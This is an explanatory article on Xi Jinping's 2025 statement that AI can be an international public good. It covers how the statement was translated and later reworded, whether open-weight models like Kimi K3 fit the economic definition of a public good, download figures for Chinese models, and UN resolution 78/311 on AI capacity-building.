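# Xi Jinping's 2025 statement that AI can be an international public good

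## What Xi said in April 2025 and how it was translated

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the party's top leaders that artificial intelligence "can be" an international public good that benefits humanity. Xi also said that China should help developing countries strengthen their technology, and so help close a global "intelligence divide", the gap between and within countries in the ability to build, run, use and govern AI. Xi made both points in a single paragraph of three sentences, and they have since appeared in Chinese speeches, letters and diplomatic plans. Analysts abroad have read them variously as an offer to poorer countries, as a sign that China is engaging with the international debate on AI safety, and as part of China's answer to American limits on chip sales.

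The Politburo is the body of about two dozen leaders at the head of the party. Roughly every six weeks its members hold a collective study session, at which an outside expert lectures on one policy subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The session of 25 April, the 20th of the current Politburo, dealt with the development and regulation of AI. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision, gave the lecture. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom the editors of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cite, wrote in 2007 that leaders also use such meetings to send signals to lower officials and to forge consensus among themselves. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.)

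Xinhua, the state news agency, published no transcript of Xi's speech, but the next day it released a readout, an official summary of the closed meeting. According to Webster and Loke in *Forum*, a set of specialists' reactions that DigiChina gathered the following week, the readout is the most extensive public account. It reports Xi's remarks indirectly, after phrases such as "Xi Jinping stressed" and "Xi Jinping pointed out", so nobody outside the room can tell which words Xi spoke and which an editor supplied. Any argument about a single word is therefore about the text the party chose to publish. That text is good enough for most purposes, since lower officials and foreign governments have to rely on it.

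### The three sentences

The last paragraph of the Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调:坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, is about the outside world. Its opening words are 人工智能可以是造福人类的国际公共产品 ("AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity"). The verb 可以是 ("can be") expresses a possibility, whereas 是 ("is") would have stated a fact about existing AI and 应该是 ("should be") would have set a goal. The noun 国际公共产品 ("international public good") is a familiar term in Chinese diplomacy, usually for something a state provides for other countries' benefit. Economists use "public good" more strictly, for things that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to keep people from using.

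The second sentence begins with 要 ("must" or "should") and has no grammatical subject, but Xi was addressing China's leaders, so the natural subject is China. The sentence lists three tasks: to cooperate widely with other countries on AI, to help the Global South with technological capacity-building, and to make a Chinese contribution to "bridging the global intelligence divide" (弥合全球智能鸿沟). The Global South is a loose name for developing countries, and China counts itself among them. Capacity-building is a United Nations term for helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, institutions and technology to do something for itself. "Contribution" is a modest word here, and Xi set no date for closing the divide and no measure of China's share in the work.

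Xi asks something of other governments only in the third sentence, where he says China should get "all parties" to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to soon form a global governance framework with broad consensus. The paragraph contains no demand that any country or company share its models, chips or data.

### What the translations change

Several English versions appeared within days. Ben Murphy translated CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and DigiChina directed its readers to this version. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets the Chinese and English side by side. Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound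 AI advancement*, reported on the readout for China Daily, an English-language state newspaper. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* contains a summary and a full translation, which differ from each other.

| Version | AI and the public good | The divide |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | 可以是 … 国际公共产品 | 全球智能鸿沟 |
| CSET | "can be an international public good" | "global intelligence rift" |
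| CSIS | "can be an international public good" | "global intelligence divide" |
| Cao, China Daily | "can serve as a global public good" | "global AI divide" |
| Geopolitechs, full translation | "can serve as an international public good" | "global AI divide" |
| Geopolitechs, summary | "should serve as an international public good" | none |

The translations of the "divide" phrase differ mostly in clarity. 鸿沟 means "chasm" and is the second half of 数字鸿沟, the ordinary Chinese term for the digital divide. "Rift", which CSET pairs with the verb "heal", loses the link to that term and suggests a quarrel. "AI divide" is the easiest for an English reader, who might take "intelligence" to mean spying. Official English has not settled on one phrase. Xinhua's English report on the session has "AI divide", but three months later the agency ran the headline *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025).

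Translating 国际 ("international") as "global" is a larger change. The Chinese text uses 国际 for the public good and 全球 ("global") for the divide and the governance framework, so the drafters had both words available. The substitution has affected one argument about where the idea came from. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing in the forum that Webster and Loke published, quotes Xi as saying "global public good" and argues that Xi borrowed the term directly from international statements such as the 2024 Venice Statement of the International Dialogue on AI Safety. That is possible, but the terms match exactly only in English. Another contributor, Kevin Neville, quotes the phrase as "international public good" and sees it as fitting China's broader diplomacy, which would explain the phrase without any borrowing.

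In the Geopolitechs summary, Xi emphasises that AI "should serve" as a public good, but the full translation further down the same page has "can serve". The slip is easy to make because the next sentence of the readout does begin with "must" or "should", but it wrongly applies that obligation to AI's role as a public good. A headline about Xi's "call to make AI a public good" overstates the text in the same way. Xi called for cooperation, help for poorer countries and common rules, but said only that AI can be a public good.

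CSET's translation has two omissions that matter to anyone relying on it alone. It leaves out the words for "broad consensus" in the last sentence, so Xi seems to want global rules quickly, with no mention of whether others agree. Earlier in the Chinese text, Xi concedes that China still has shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies, then tells officials to face up to the gap. CSET omits the concession but keeps the instruction, so the word "disparities" in its version has nothing to refer to. CSIS includes both sentences.

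### The rest of the readout

That concession is more central to the document than the public good. The headline mentions self-reliance and an orientation towards applications. Six paragraphs report the speech Xi gave after the lecture, and the first four are about China's own AI. Xi called AI a strategic technology and told officials to keep a firm hold on the initiative in developing and governing it. He said China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to "win superiority", in CSET's translation. He also said it must concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and build a system of hardware and software that is 自主可控, "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's editors explain the first half of that term as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies. Xi then listed China's strengths (data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI, a huge market) and the policies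 that should support the industry, from tax and government procurement to AI education at every level of schooling.

The fifth paragraph is on risk. Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented" risks, and that China should speed up its laws and ethical norms and build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not specify which risks he meant. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was the first time the leadership had called AI risks "unprecedented". They also noted that documents at this level often give safety only a sentence or two.

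The Politburo had held one earlier study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. In DigiChina's translation of that session's readout, Xi already wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" and AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable". The readout refers to the rest of the world mainly in terms of competition, describing AI as a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology. It doesn't mention a public good, a divide between countries, or the Global South, and it covers risk in a few lines of a paragraph about public services. The 2025 passage on self-reliance thus continued an old theme. The closing paragraph was new to the study sessions, although China had already launched its Global AI Governance Initiative and sponsored a UN resolution on AI capacity-building.

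Some things that commentators associate with the statement are not in the readout. Xi did not mention the United States or export controls, the rules that forbid selling listed technology abroad without a licence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy, but that is an inference from timing and context. Xi did not mention open source either, though the phrase "open sharing" appears in reference to data resources. He also promised no sum of money, number of training places or programme. Cao's article in China Daily mentions American tariffs and the open-source models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as the newspaper's own background, but readers could easily attribute these references to Xi.

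Helen Toner of CSET wrote in DigiChina's forum that the readout was largely consistent with years of party messaging and did not mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence. The exception was the "prominent billing" for international engagement and capacity-building in the Global South, which had a whole paragraph to itself. Toner thought this theme would very likely persist as the United States withdrew from international leadership. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the main message was that Chinese leaders believe they can win the competition with the United States by putting AI to use, while American companies pursue artificial general intelligence. Loke also interpreted the public-good sentence as a "growing commitment" to supporting the Global South with technology and governance know-how. The readout supports Loke's view of the direction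 of policy, but it is weaker evidence of commitment because Xi promised nothing specific that anyone could later check.

### The wording after April 2025

Toner's prediction soon proved correct. On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event with a diplomatic meeting attached, issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its first sentence, in the text that Huanqiu published as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), repeats the April phrase almost exactly: AI "can also be" an international public good that benefits humanity. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), Li addressed how to harness AI "as a global public good", though this is the agency's paraphrase. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he also called for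 the early formation of a global framework with broad consensus, a call that repeats the third sentence of the April paragraph.

In September, an official text did use "should" instead of "can". Xi stressed in a letter to an industry fair in Chongqing that AI "should be an international public good that benefits humanity", in the English of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025). Anyone who wants to quote Xi as setting a goal can cite that letter, but it doesn't change the wording of the April readout.

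The wording shifted further on 1 November 2025, when Xi addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. In that speech, *习近平在亚太经合组织第三十二次领导人非正式会议第二阶段会议上的讲话(全文)* (2025), he said he hoped that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed, would provide the international community with "public goods on AI". These were things an organisation would supply through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards, whereas in April the possible public good was AI itself. The news site TechInformed missed the difference and reported that Xi was "calling for AI to be treated as" a public good. Xi also spoke of a "digital and AI divide", limited to the Asia-Pacific, and of cooperation on open-source technologies, which was absent from the April readout.

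By the following summer, Xi was describing China as a supplier of international public goods. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, shortly after WAICO was established there. The Chinese text of the speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), says China has always been committed to being a "provider of international public goods" (国际公共产品的提供者) in AI. The official English, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), is a little flatter, saying China is "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". Xi then listed what China had contributed since launching its governance initiative: the UN resolution, an action plan on capacity-building, a cooperation initiative and WAICO itself. These are diplomatic products, and the list included no AI model, though Xi encouraged open source elsewhere in the speech. Xi described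 AI itself more loosely, as an invaluable asset embodying humanity's collective wisdom.

In the same speech, Xi used a new term for the divide, 数智鸿沟, which combines the first characters of "digital" (数字) and "intelligent" (智能). The official translation was "the AI and digital divides". He also made a stronger moral case, warning against "new historical injustice" in AI, and this time backed it with pledges of training places and cooperation centres for developing countries. The sentence about aligning strategies, rules and standards was nearly unchanged from April 2025.

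Four months later, Xi gave two speeches at APEC, which China hosted in Shenzhen. Neither his address to business leaders on 18 November 2026, *习近平在亚太经合组织工商领导人峰会上的主旨演讲（全文）* (2026), nor his address to heads of government the next day, *习近平在亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议上的讲话（全文）* (2026), contains the words for "public good" or "divide". Both mention AI, chiefly as a source of growth. The second also mentions capacity-building, but in a passage on energy, food security and corruption. APEC's economic focus may explain some of this, although Xi had used versions of both phrases there a year earlier. Two omissions so soon after the Shanghai speech are weak evidence of a change in policy. It is more likely that Xi uses these phrases when the subject is AI governance but not when it is trade.

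## What an international public good is, and whether AI is one

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can easily keep people out). A flood wall is an example, since it protects every house behind it whether or not the owner helped to pay. Paul Samuelson expressed non-rivalry mathematically in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). With a private good such as bread, the amounts that individuals consume add up to the total supply: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. With a public good, each person consumes the whole supply, so xᵢ = X for every person i. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because people have little reason to pay if a seller can't exclude them.

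Many goods are either non-rival or non-excludable, but not both. Economists call a good that is non-rival but excludable, such as a subscription television channel, a club good.

*Global Public Goods* (1999), a study for the United Nations Development Programme edited by Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern, calls a public good global if its benefits reach more than one group of countries, a broad range of people within them, and future generations. The eradication of smallpox clearly meets all three conditions.

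### The Chinese diplomatic sense

Chinese diplomats use the term with a focus on who provides the good, and rarely mention the two economic tests. In the West, the economist Charles Kindleberger also focused on the provider when he argued in the 1970s that a stable world economy needs a leading power to provide things like open markets and emergency credit.

The fullest recent account of the Chinese usage for AI comes from Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, an article on the theory page of People's Daily, the party's newspaper. Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying works at a research centre on Xi Jinping's thought. Writing a month after Xi described China as a provider of such goods, they sorted what China offers into four kinds:

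- Governance: China's own way of regulating AI, with rules that vary by level of risk and trial schemes for new products, as an approach that others can draw on.
- Technology: open-source models, for countries that cannot train advanced models themselves.
- Institutions: chiefly WAICO.
- Capacity: training places, application centres and similar help for developing countries.

Only some of this fits an economist's definition of a public good. Any government can copy a regulatory idea without using it up, but each training place goes to one person. The article ends by saying that China is "driving AI to become an international public good", which, like Xi's "can be", describes something AI might become.

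### Applying the two tests

Whether AI is a public good depends on which part of it one means.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep people out? | Nearest economic type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, once published | No | Hardly, though a licence can forbid some uses | Public good, with legal limits |
| Paid online model | Yes, when the machines are busy | Yes, by price, account or country | Club good or private good |
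| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Place on a training course | Yes, although the knowledge can spread afterwards | Yes | Private good, even if free |
| Technical standard | No, and it usually gains value as more people adopt it | Not if the text is free and no patents cover it | Public good, if free to use |

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose maker lets others download its weights. These downloadable weights are the best candidate in the table, but using them requires machines, which fail both tests.

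### A worked example: Kimi K3

Xue and Chen's example of a Chinese open model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they describe as the largest open-source model in the world. According to *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the download, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a 4-bit format, so the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Accelerators, the chips that run large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take 18 of them to hold the weights alone.

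The real files are somewhat bigger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which raises the minimum to 20 accelerators. Part of the difference probably comes from the scaling factor that the format also stores for each small block of parameters. A working system needs still more memory for the text it is processing. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), which saves computation. But different tokens use different parts of the model, so all of it has to stay loaded to run at normal speeds. Newer chips have more memory, and about six of the largest might be enough, but they are also expensive.

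A university in Nairobi and a bank in São Paulo can therefore both have a complete copy of Kimi K3 without taking anything from each other, but they cannot both use the same 20 accelerators at full capacity. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run the model on their own machines, because of the cost. Most will rent it by the token from a company that has the hardware. At launch, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model. A low price lets more people use a rented model, but the service is still excludable if it cuts off people who don't pay.

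Moonshot has also kept some power to exclude. K3 was available only through the company's own platform for eleven days, until the weights came out on 27 July 2026, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on AI and China. Under the licence, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence for the previous version, K2, required large commercial users only to display the model's name. Willison points out that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source", a distinction that Xue and Chen do not make.

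The licence is a response to the funding problem that economists predict for public goods. Training a model of this size is expensive, and a company that gives the model away has to earn the money back another way. Moonshot does so by charging the large hosts, but not researchers or most ordinary users.

Small models come much closer to the textbook definition of a public good. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop. The hardware is still a private good, but many people already own it.

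### AI safety as a global public good

Before Xi's speech, some researchers had made a separate claim, that AI safety is a global public good. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Xue Lan was the lead author of a report that made this claim. The claim later appeared in the 2024 Venice Statement, from a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Xue, and in an Oxford University paper whose co-authors included close collaborators of his.

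AI safety meets the economic tests for a public good rather well. If a developer prevents a model from escaping human control, people everywhere are safer, and nobody can exclude a particular country from that benefit. But treating safety as a public good can lead to the opposite policy from treating AI itself as one. Someone who wants to spread the benefits of AI has a reason to publish model weights, while someone worried about catastrophic misuse may want to withhold the weights of the most capable models, because a developer cannot recall a copy once it is out.

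Scott Singer, in the forum that DigiChina published after the Politburo session, took Xi's use of the phrase as a sign that China was engaging with the international debate on AI safety and that ideas developed abroad could take root in Chinese policy. He hoped this might open "narrow but viable pathways" to shared norms. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor thought it plausible that the safety researchers had influenced Xi's language, but pointed out that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI for the world rather than AI safety. Xi did mention global governance in the same paragraph, but in connection with capacity-building. ChinaTalk thought the aim was to establish common rules that would help Chinese AI spread and prevent a backlash against it.

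ChinaTalk's reading of the sentence is better. The readout deals with risk in the preceding paragraph, which is about China's own laws and monitoring and doesn't mention a public good. Singer's larger point, that the leadership had begun to take AI risk more seriously, depends on that paragraph, not on the phrase "international public good". Xue and Chen later used the term in both senses in one article, urging all nations to treat the safety and control of AI as "vital international public goods". The safety sense had therefore reached the party's newspaper by August 2026, but that is little evidence of where Xi's wording came from sixteen months earlier.

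### Whether "international" means selective

ChinaTalk also saw significance in the word "international" (国际), which refers to dealings between nations, which don't treat all other nations alike. "Global" (全球) instead suggests the world as a single whole. The contributor's reading, which they admit is cynical, is that Xi was telling developing countries they would get a good deal if they worked with China.

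Later usage does not support this. Xue and Chen call AI safety an "international" public good in the English text of their article, although nobody can limit protection from a runaway AI system to friendly countries. Conversely, a Chinese government plan uses "global" for goods meant for a chosen group of countries. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, quotes the plan's promise of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South".

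The suspicion of selective sharing is still reasonable, but it applies to some of China's offers more than others. China can decide who gets a training place, and it has promised cooperation centres to particular regional blocs, but published weights are available to its rivals as well. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, says that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many of these were only compressed or converted versions, but American companies still used Chinese weights without needing Beijing's approval.

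### How far Chinese open models have spread

The best evidence for Xi's claim is that so many people use Chinese open-source models. Xue and Chen say that downloads of these models have passed 10 billion worldwide. The figure comes from an official at China's industry ministry. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) quoted the official in July but did not explain how the ministry had counted the downloads.

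Independent counts are much lower but also show that Chinese models are widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, 70 percent of new models adapted from an existing one were based on Chinese models. The ministry's figure of 10 billion could still be right, because the report's count ended four months earlier, left out image generators and several other types of model, and did not cover Chinese download sites such as ModelScope.

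Growth since then has been fast. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT). Alibaba claims over 3 billion across all platforms, but CCPIT presents that as a cumulative total and Fortune (2026) as a six-month figure, so the Hugging Face number is safer to use.

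Downloads are a poor measure of use because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads on the site and those with over 100 billion for just 1 percent, according to Wallstreetcn's summary. The totals therefore mostly reflect small models, the ones people can run without renting anything, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the use of models like Kimi K3.

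Two other measures are closer to actual use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models researchers name in their papers. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that open-weight use, so roughly a quarter of these papers used a Chinese open-weight model. OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many models, handled 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3–9 August 2026, of which Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* (2026). OpenRouter is only one platform, however. It is popular with developers who compare prices, and its customers are buying a hosted service.

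All of these figures sort models by where the developer is based. They don't show how much of the use is in poorer countries, which matters a good deal for a claim about benefiting humanity.

### The dependence objection

In DigiChina's forum on the July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. The stack is all the layers an AI service rests on, from chips to applications. She sees WAICO as another way developing countries would end up using it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on the security side of relations with China, describes how free weights and low prices bring users, whose work improves the models, which then attract more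 users.

A model can be a public good despite all this. The American satellite navigation system GPS offers its civilian signal to everyone for free, and an additional receiver doesn't reduce the service for others. GPS also left much of the world relying on the US military, which is one reason China and the European Union built their own systems. Schaefer's objection is about what China gains and what might happen later, but a model can raise both concerns and still help its users now.

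Open weights also create less dependence than closed online models. A country that relies on a closed model can lose access overnight if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the service, whereas downloaded weights keep working. 龙玥's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes this case for businesses, arguing that a technology company won't want to hand its core abilities to a black box it cannot control. Delangue's company depends on open models for its business, but the argument is sound. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* agrees that open weights free people from a particular vendor, but adds that if the maker keeps the training data and code private, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Taiwan has acted on a similar worry. Costigan notes that it is developing a model based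 on its own government data and languages, partly to rely less on Chinese models.

The risk grows over time because nobody is obliged to publish the next version. Schaefer mentions speculation that Chinese companies will soon stop releasing their best models, as training costs rise and more powerful models become more dangerous to release. She took Xi's July speech as a sign that China wasn't ready to do so yet. If they did stop, a health ministry that had built its services around one family of models would have to choose between an ageing free version and a paid new one.

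The harm from that would depend on how easily people can switch, and so far developers have switched quickly. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives based on Meta's Llama fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent by February 2026, while Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent. They also found unusually strong early demand for two American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, so the alternatives that Schaefer found lacking exist to some extent. Developers who dropped Llama that quickly could presumably drop Qwen too, but a government department with a procurement cycle and staff trained on one system would take longer.

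## The intelligence divide and the UN resolution on AI capacity-building

Free model weights do little for a country that lacks the machines to run them and the engineers to adapt them. This is the main difference between the intelligence divide and the older digital divide, which was about who had a computer and an internet connection. A country can fall behind in AI even if almost everyone there is online. Its universities may have to rent accelerators abroad and pay in dollars. It may have too few engineers, or lose them to richer countries. Models may handle its languages badly because developers had little training text in those languages. Its government may also have no part in writing the AI rules that companies and other governments follow.

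The older gap in internet access still matters, since nobody can use an online chatbot without a connection. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311, 2024) describes poor connectivity and a shortage of skills as a "fundamental challenge" that can widen the gap in AI.

### How wide the divide is

Computing power is very unevenly spread. Researchers at Oxford University found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, according to a count published by the New York Times in June 2025. The count covers what large cloud companies offer their customers and excludes private and government machines, but few poor countries are likely to have many of those.

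AI use is less concentrated. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North had used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. The estimate starts from Microsoft's own usage data, so it is rougher for countries where fewer people use its products.

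In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. In 2023, advanced economies averaged 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index measures general readiness and does not count accelerators or users. Because of this, and because the figures date from the year after ChatGPT came out, they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in 2026.

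### "New historical injustice"

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi asked how AI could be for all "when the divide keeps widening". He ended his passage on developing countries by urging governments to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" (新的历史不公). He did not say what the old injustices were or who had committed them. The speech opens with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but only as examples of progress.

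Analysts consulted for CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) trace the warning to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. China industrialised late, and in the party's account of the nineteenth century, foreign powers took advantage of its weakness. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, points to recent export controls and corporate blacklists that limit access to advanced technology. Xi also told the conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

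Both explanations are plausible, but they call for different remedies. Training and cheap models would help a country that has fallen behind. If the injustice is exclusion, the countries imposing restrictions would need to lift them. Xi's sentence supports the first explanation more directly because it is about capacity-building, while his complaint about national security comes in a separate passage on risk.

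In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Johanna Costigan thought an offer of protection from exclusion would probably matter more to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. She also thought China's claim to be a developing country was becoming harder to sustain.

### What resolution 78/311 asks for

China had already made a version of this case at the United Nations through resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reported that it had over 140 sponsors, including the United States. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, counts only "over 27 developing countries", probably those that had signed the draft before others joined. The resolution covers only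 civilian uses of AI.

Five of its fifteen numbered paragraphs matter most here:

- Paragraph 1 sets the aim. The Assembly "resolves to bridge" AI and other digital divides "between and within countries" and to increase cooperation on capacity-building.
- Paragraph 5 lists the means, among them policy exchanges, technology transfer, training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres.
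- Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used this paragraph against American restrictions on the day of the vote-free adoption.
- Paragraph 7 asks governments to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI, to protect linguistic diversity in training data, and to promote "digital public goods".
- Paragraph 15 asks the UN Secretary-General to report on the particular challenges that developing countries face, with recommendations.

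Paragraph 5 is addressed to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". That wording suits China, which can act as a donor without giving up its status as a developing country. Correa, head of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, notes that China leads the world in generative AI patents.

The same paragraph limits technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms". The owner of a technology can therefore refuse if it dislikes the price or conditions, and a poor country gains no right to a model, a chip design or a cheaper licence. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals go further on environmental technology, because in them governments agreed to promote transfer on "favourable" terms, including concessional ones. Lederer's report mentions "transferring technology to developing countries" but leaves out the condition of mutual agreement, which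 makes the resolution sound more demanding than it is.

The resolution binds no government and specifies no funding. Most of its verbs are "encourages" and "calls upon". Paragraph 15 gives the Secretary-General a task with a deadline, the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, but the work must be done "within existing resources", so it brought no new funding. The text never names computing power, the most expensive part of the divide to close. Paragraph 4 comes closest, with a call to expand access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills".

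The resolution does not call AI a public good. "Digital public goods" is a UN term for particular open resources, such as software, data sets or AI models, that meet certain standards and serve development. A single open model might qualify, but the term does not cover AI as a whole.

### The American resolution

The United States had led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, 78/265, which passed on 21 March 2024. It called on countries to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks, with the aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Lederer gives 123 co-sponsors, including China. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined at the last minute. Neither resolution is binding, and both deal with civilian AI.

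Fu fairly described the two texts as complementary, calling the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. The American resolution had already referred to AI and other digital divides between and within countries. The Chinese resolution was devoted to the issue and listed more remedies. It also reaffirmed the American resolution and repeated its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which must have made it easier for the United States to support.

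Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and described it and the American resolution as moves in a tug of war. Despite their rivalry, the two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions, neither of which required them to give anything up. Fu thanked the United States for "the positive role" it had played throughout the process.

### What reappeared in April 2025

The closing paragraph of the April 2025 readout took up part of the resolution and added things the Assembly had not agreed to.

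| Idea | Resolution 78/311 | Last paragraph of the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Divide in AI | Between and within countries | Global |
| Help for developing countries | Capacity-building that follows each country's own priorities | Technological capacity-building for the Global South |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | No mention |
| Public goods | Particular digital tools | AI "can be" one |
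| Human rights | In several paragraphs | No mention |
| The UN | Central role in development cooperation | No mention |
| Common strategies, rules and standards | No such call | A call to align them and soon form a global framework |

The readout's paragraph is only three sentences long, so the missing references to human rights and the UN show little by themselves. Xi mentioned the UN's "important role" in his 2026 speech. The omission of "within countries" is more interesting, because the resolution's divide also runs between cities and villages or between men and women, which gives every government work to do at home. The readout describes the divide as global and China's role as helping other countries.

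The last row of the table contains the larger addition, and China later founded an organisation with that alignment as one of its functions.

### From the 2024 plan to WAICO

China followed the resolution with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented in New York in September 2024. Under the plan, China promised to hold ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025.

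Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), ten were African and twelve Asian, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month.

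The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, according to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names 37, counting China among the original 29. Another country may have joined since, or the ministry may not have counted China among the first 29.

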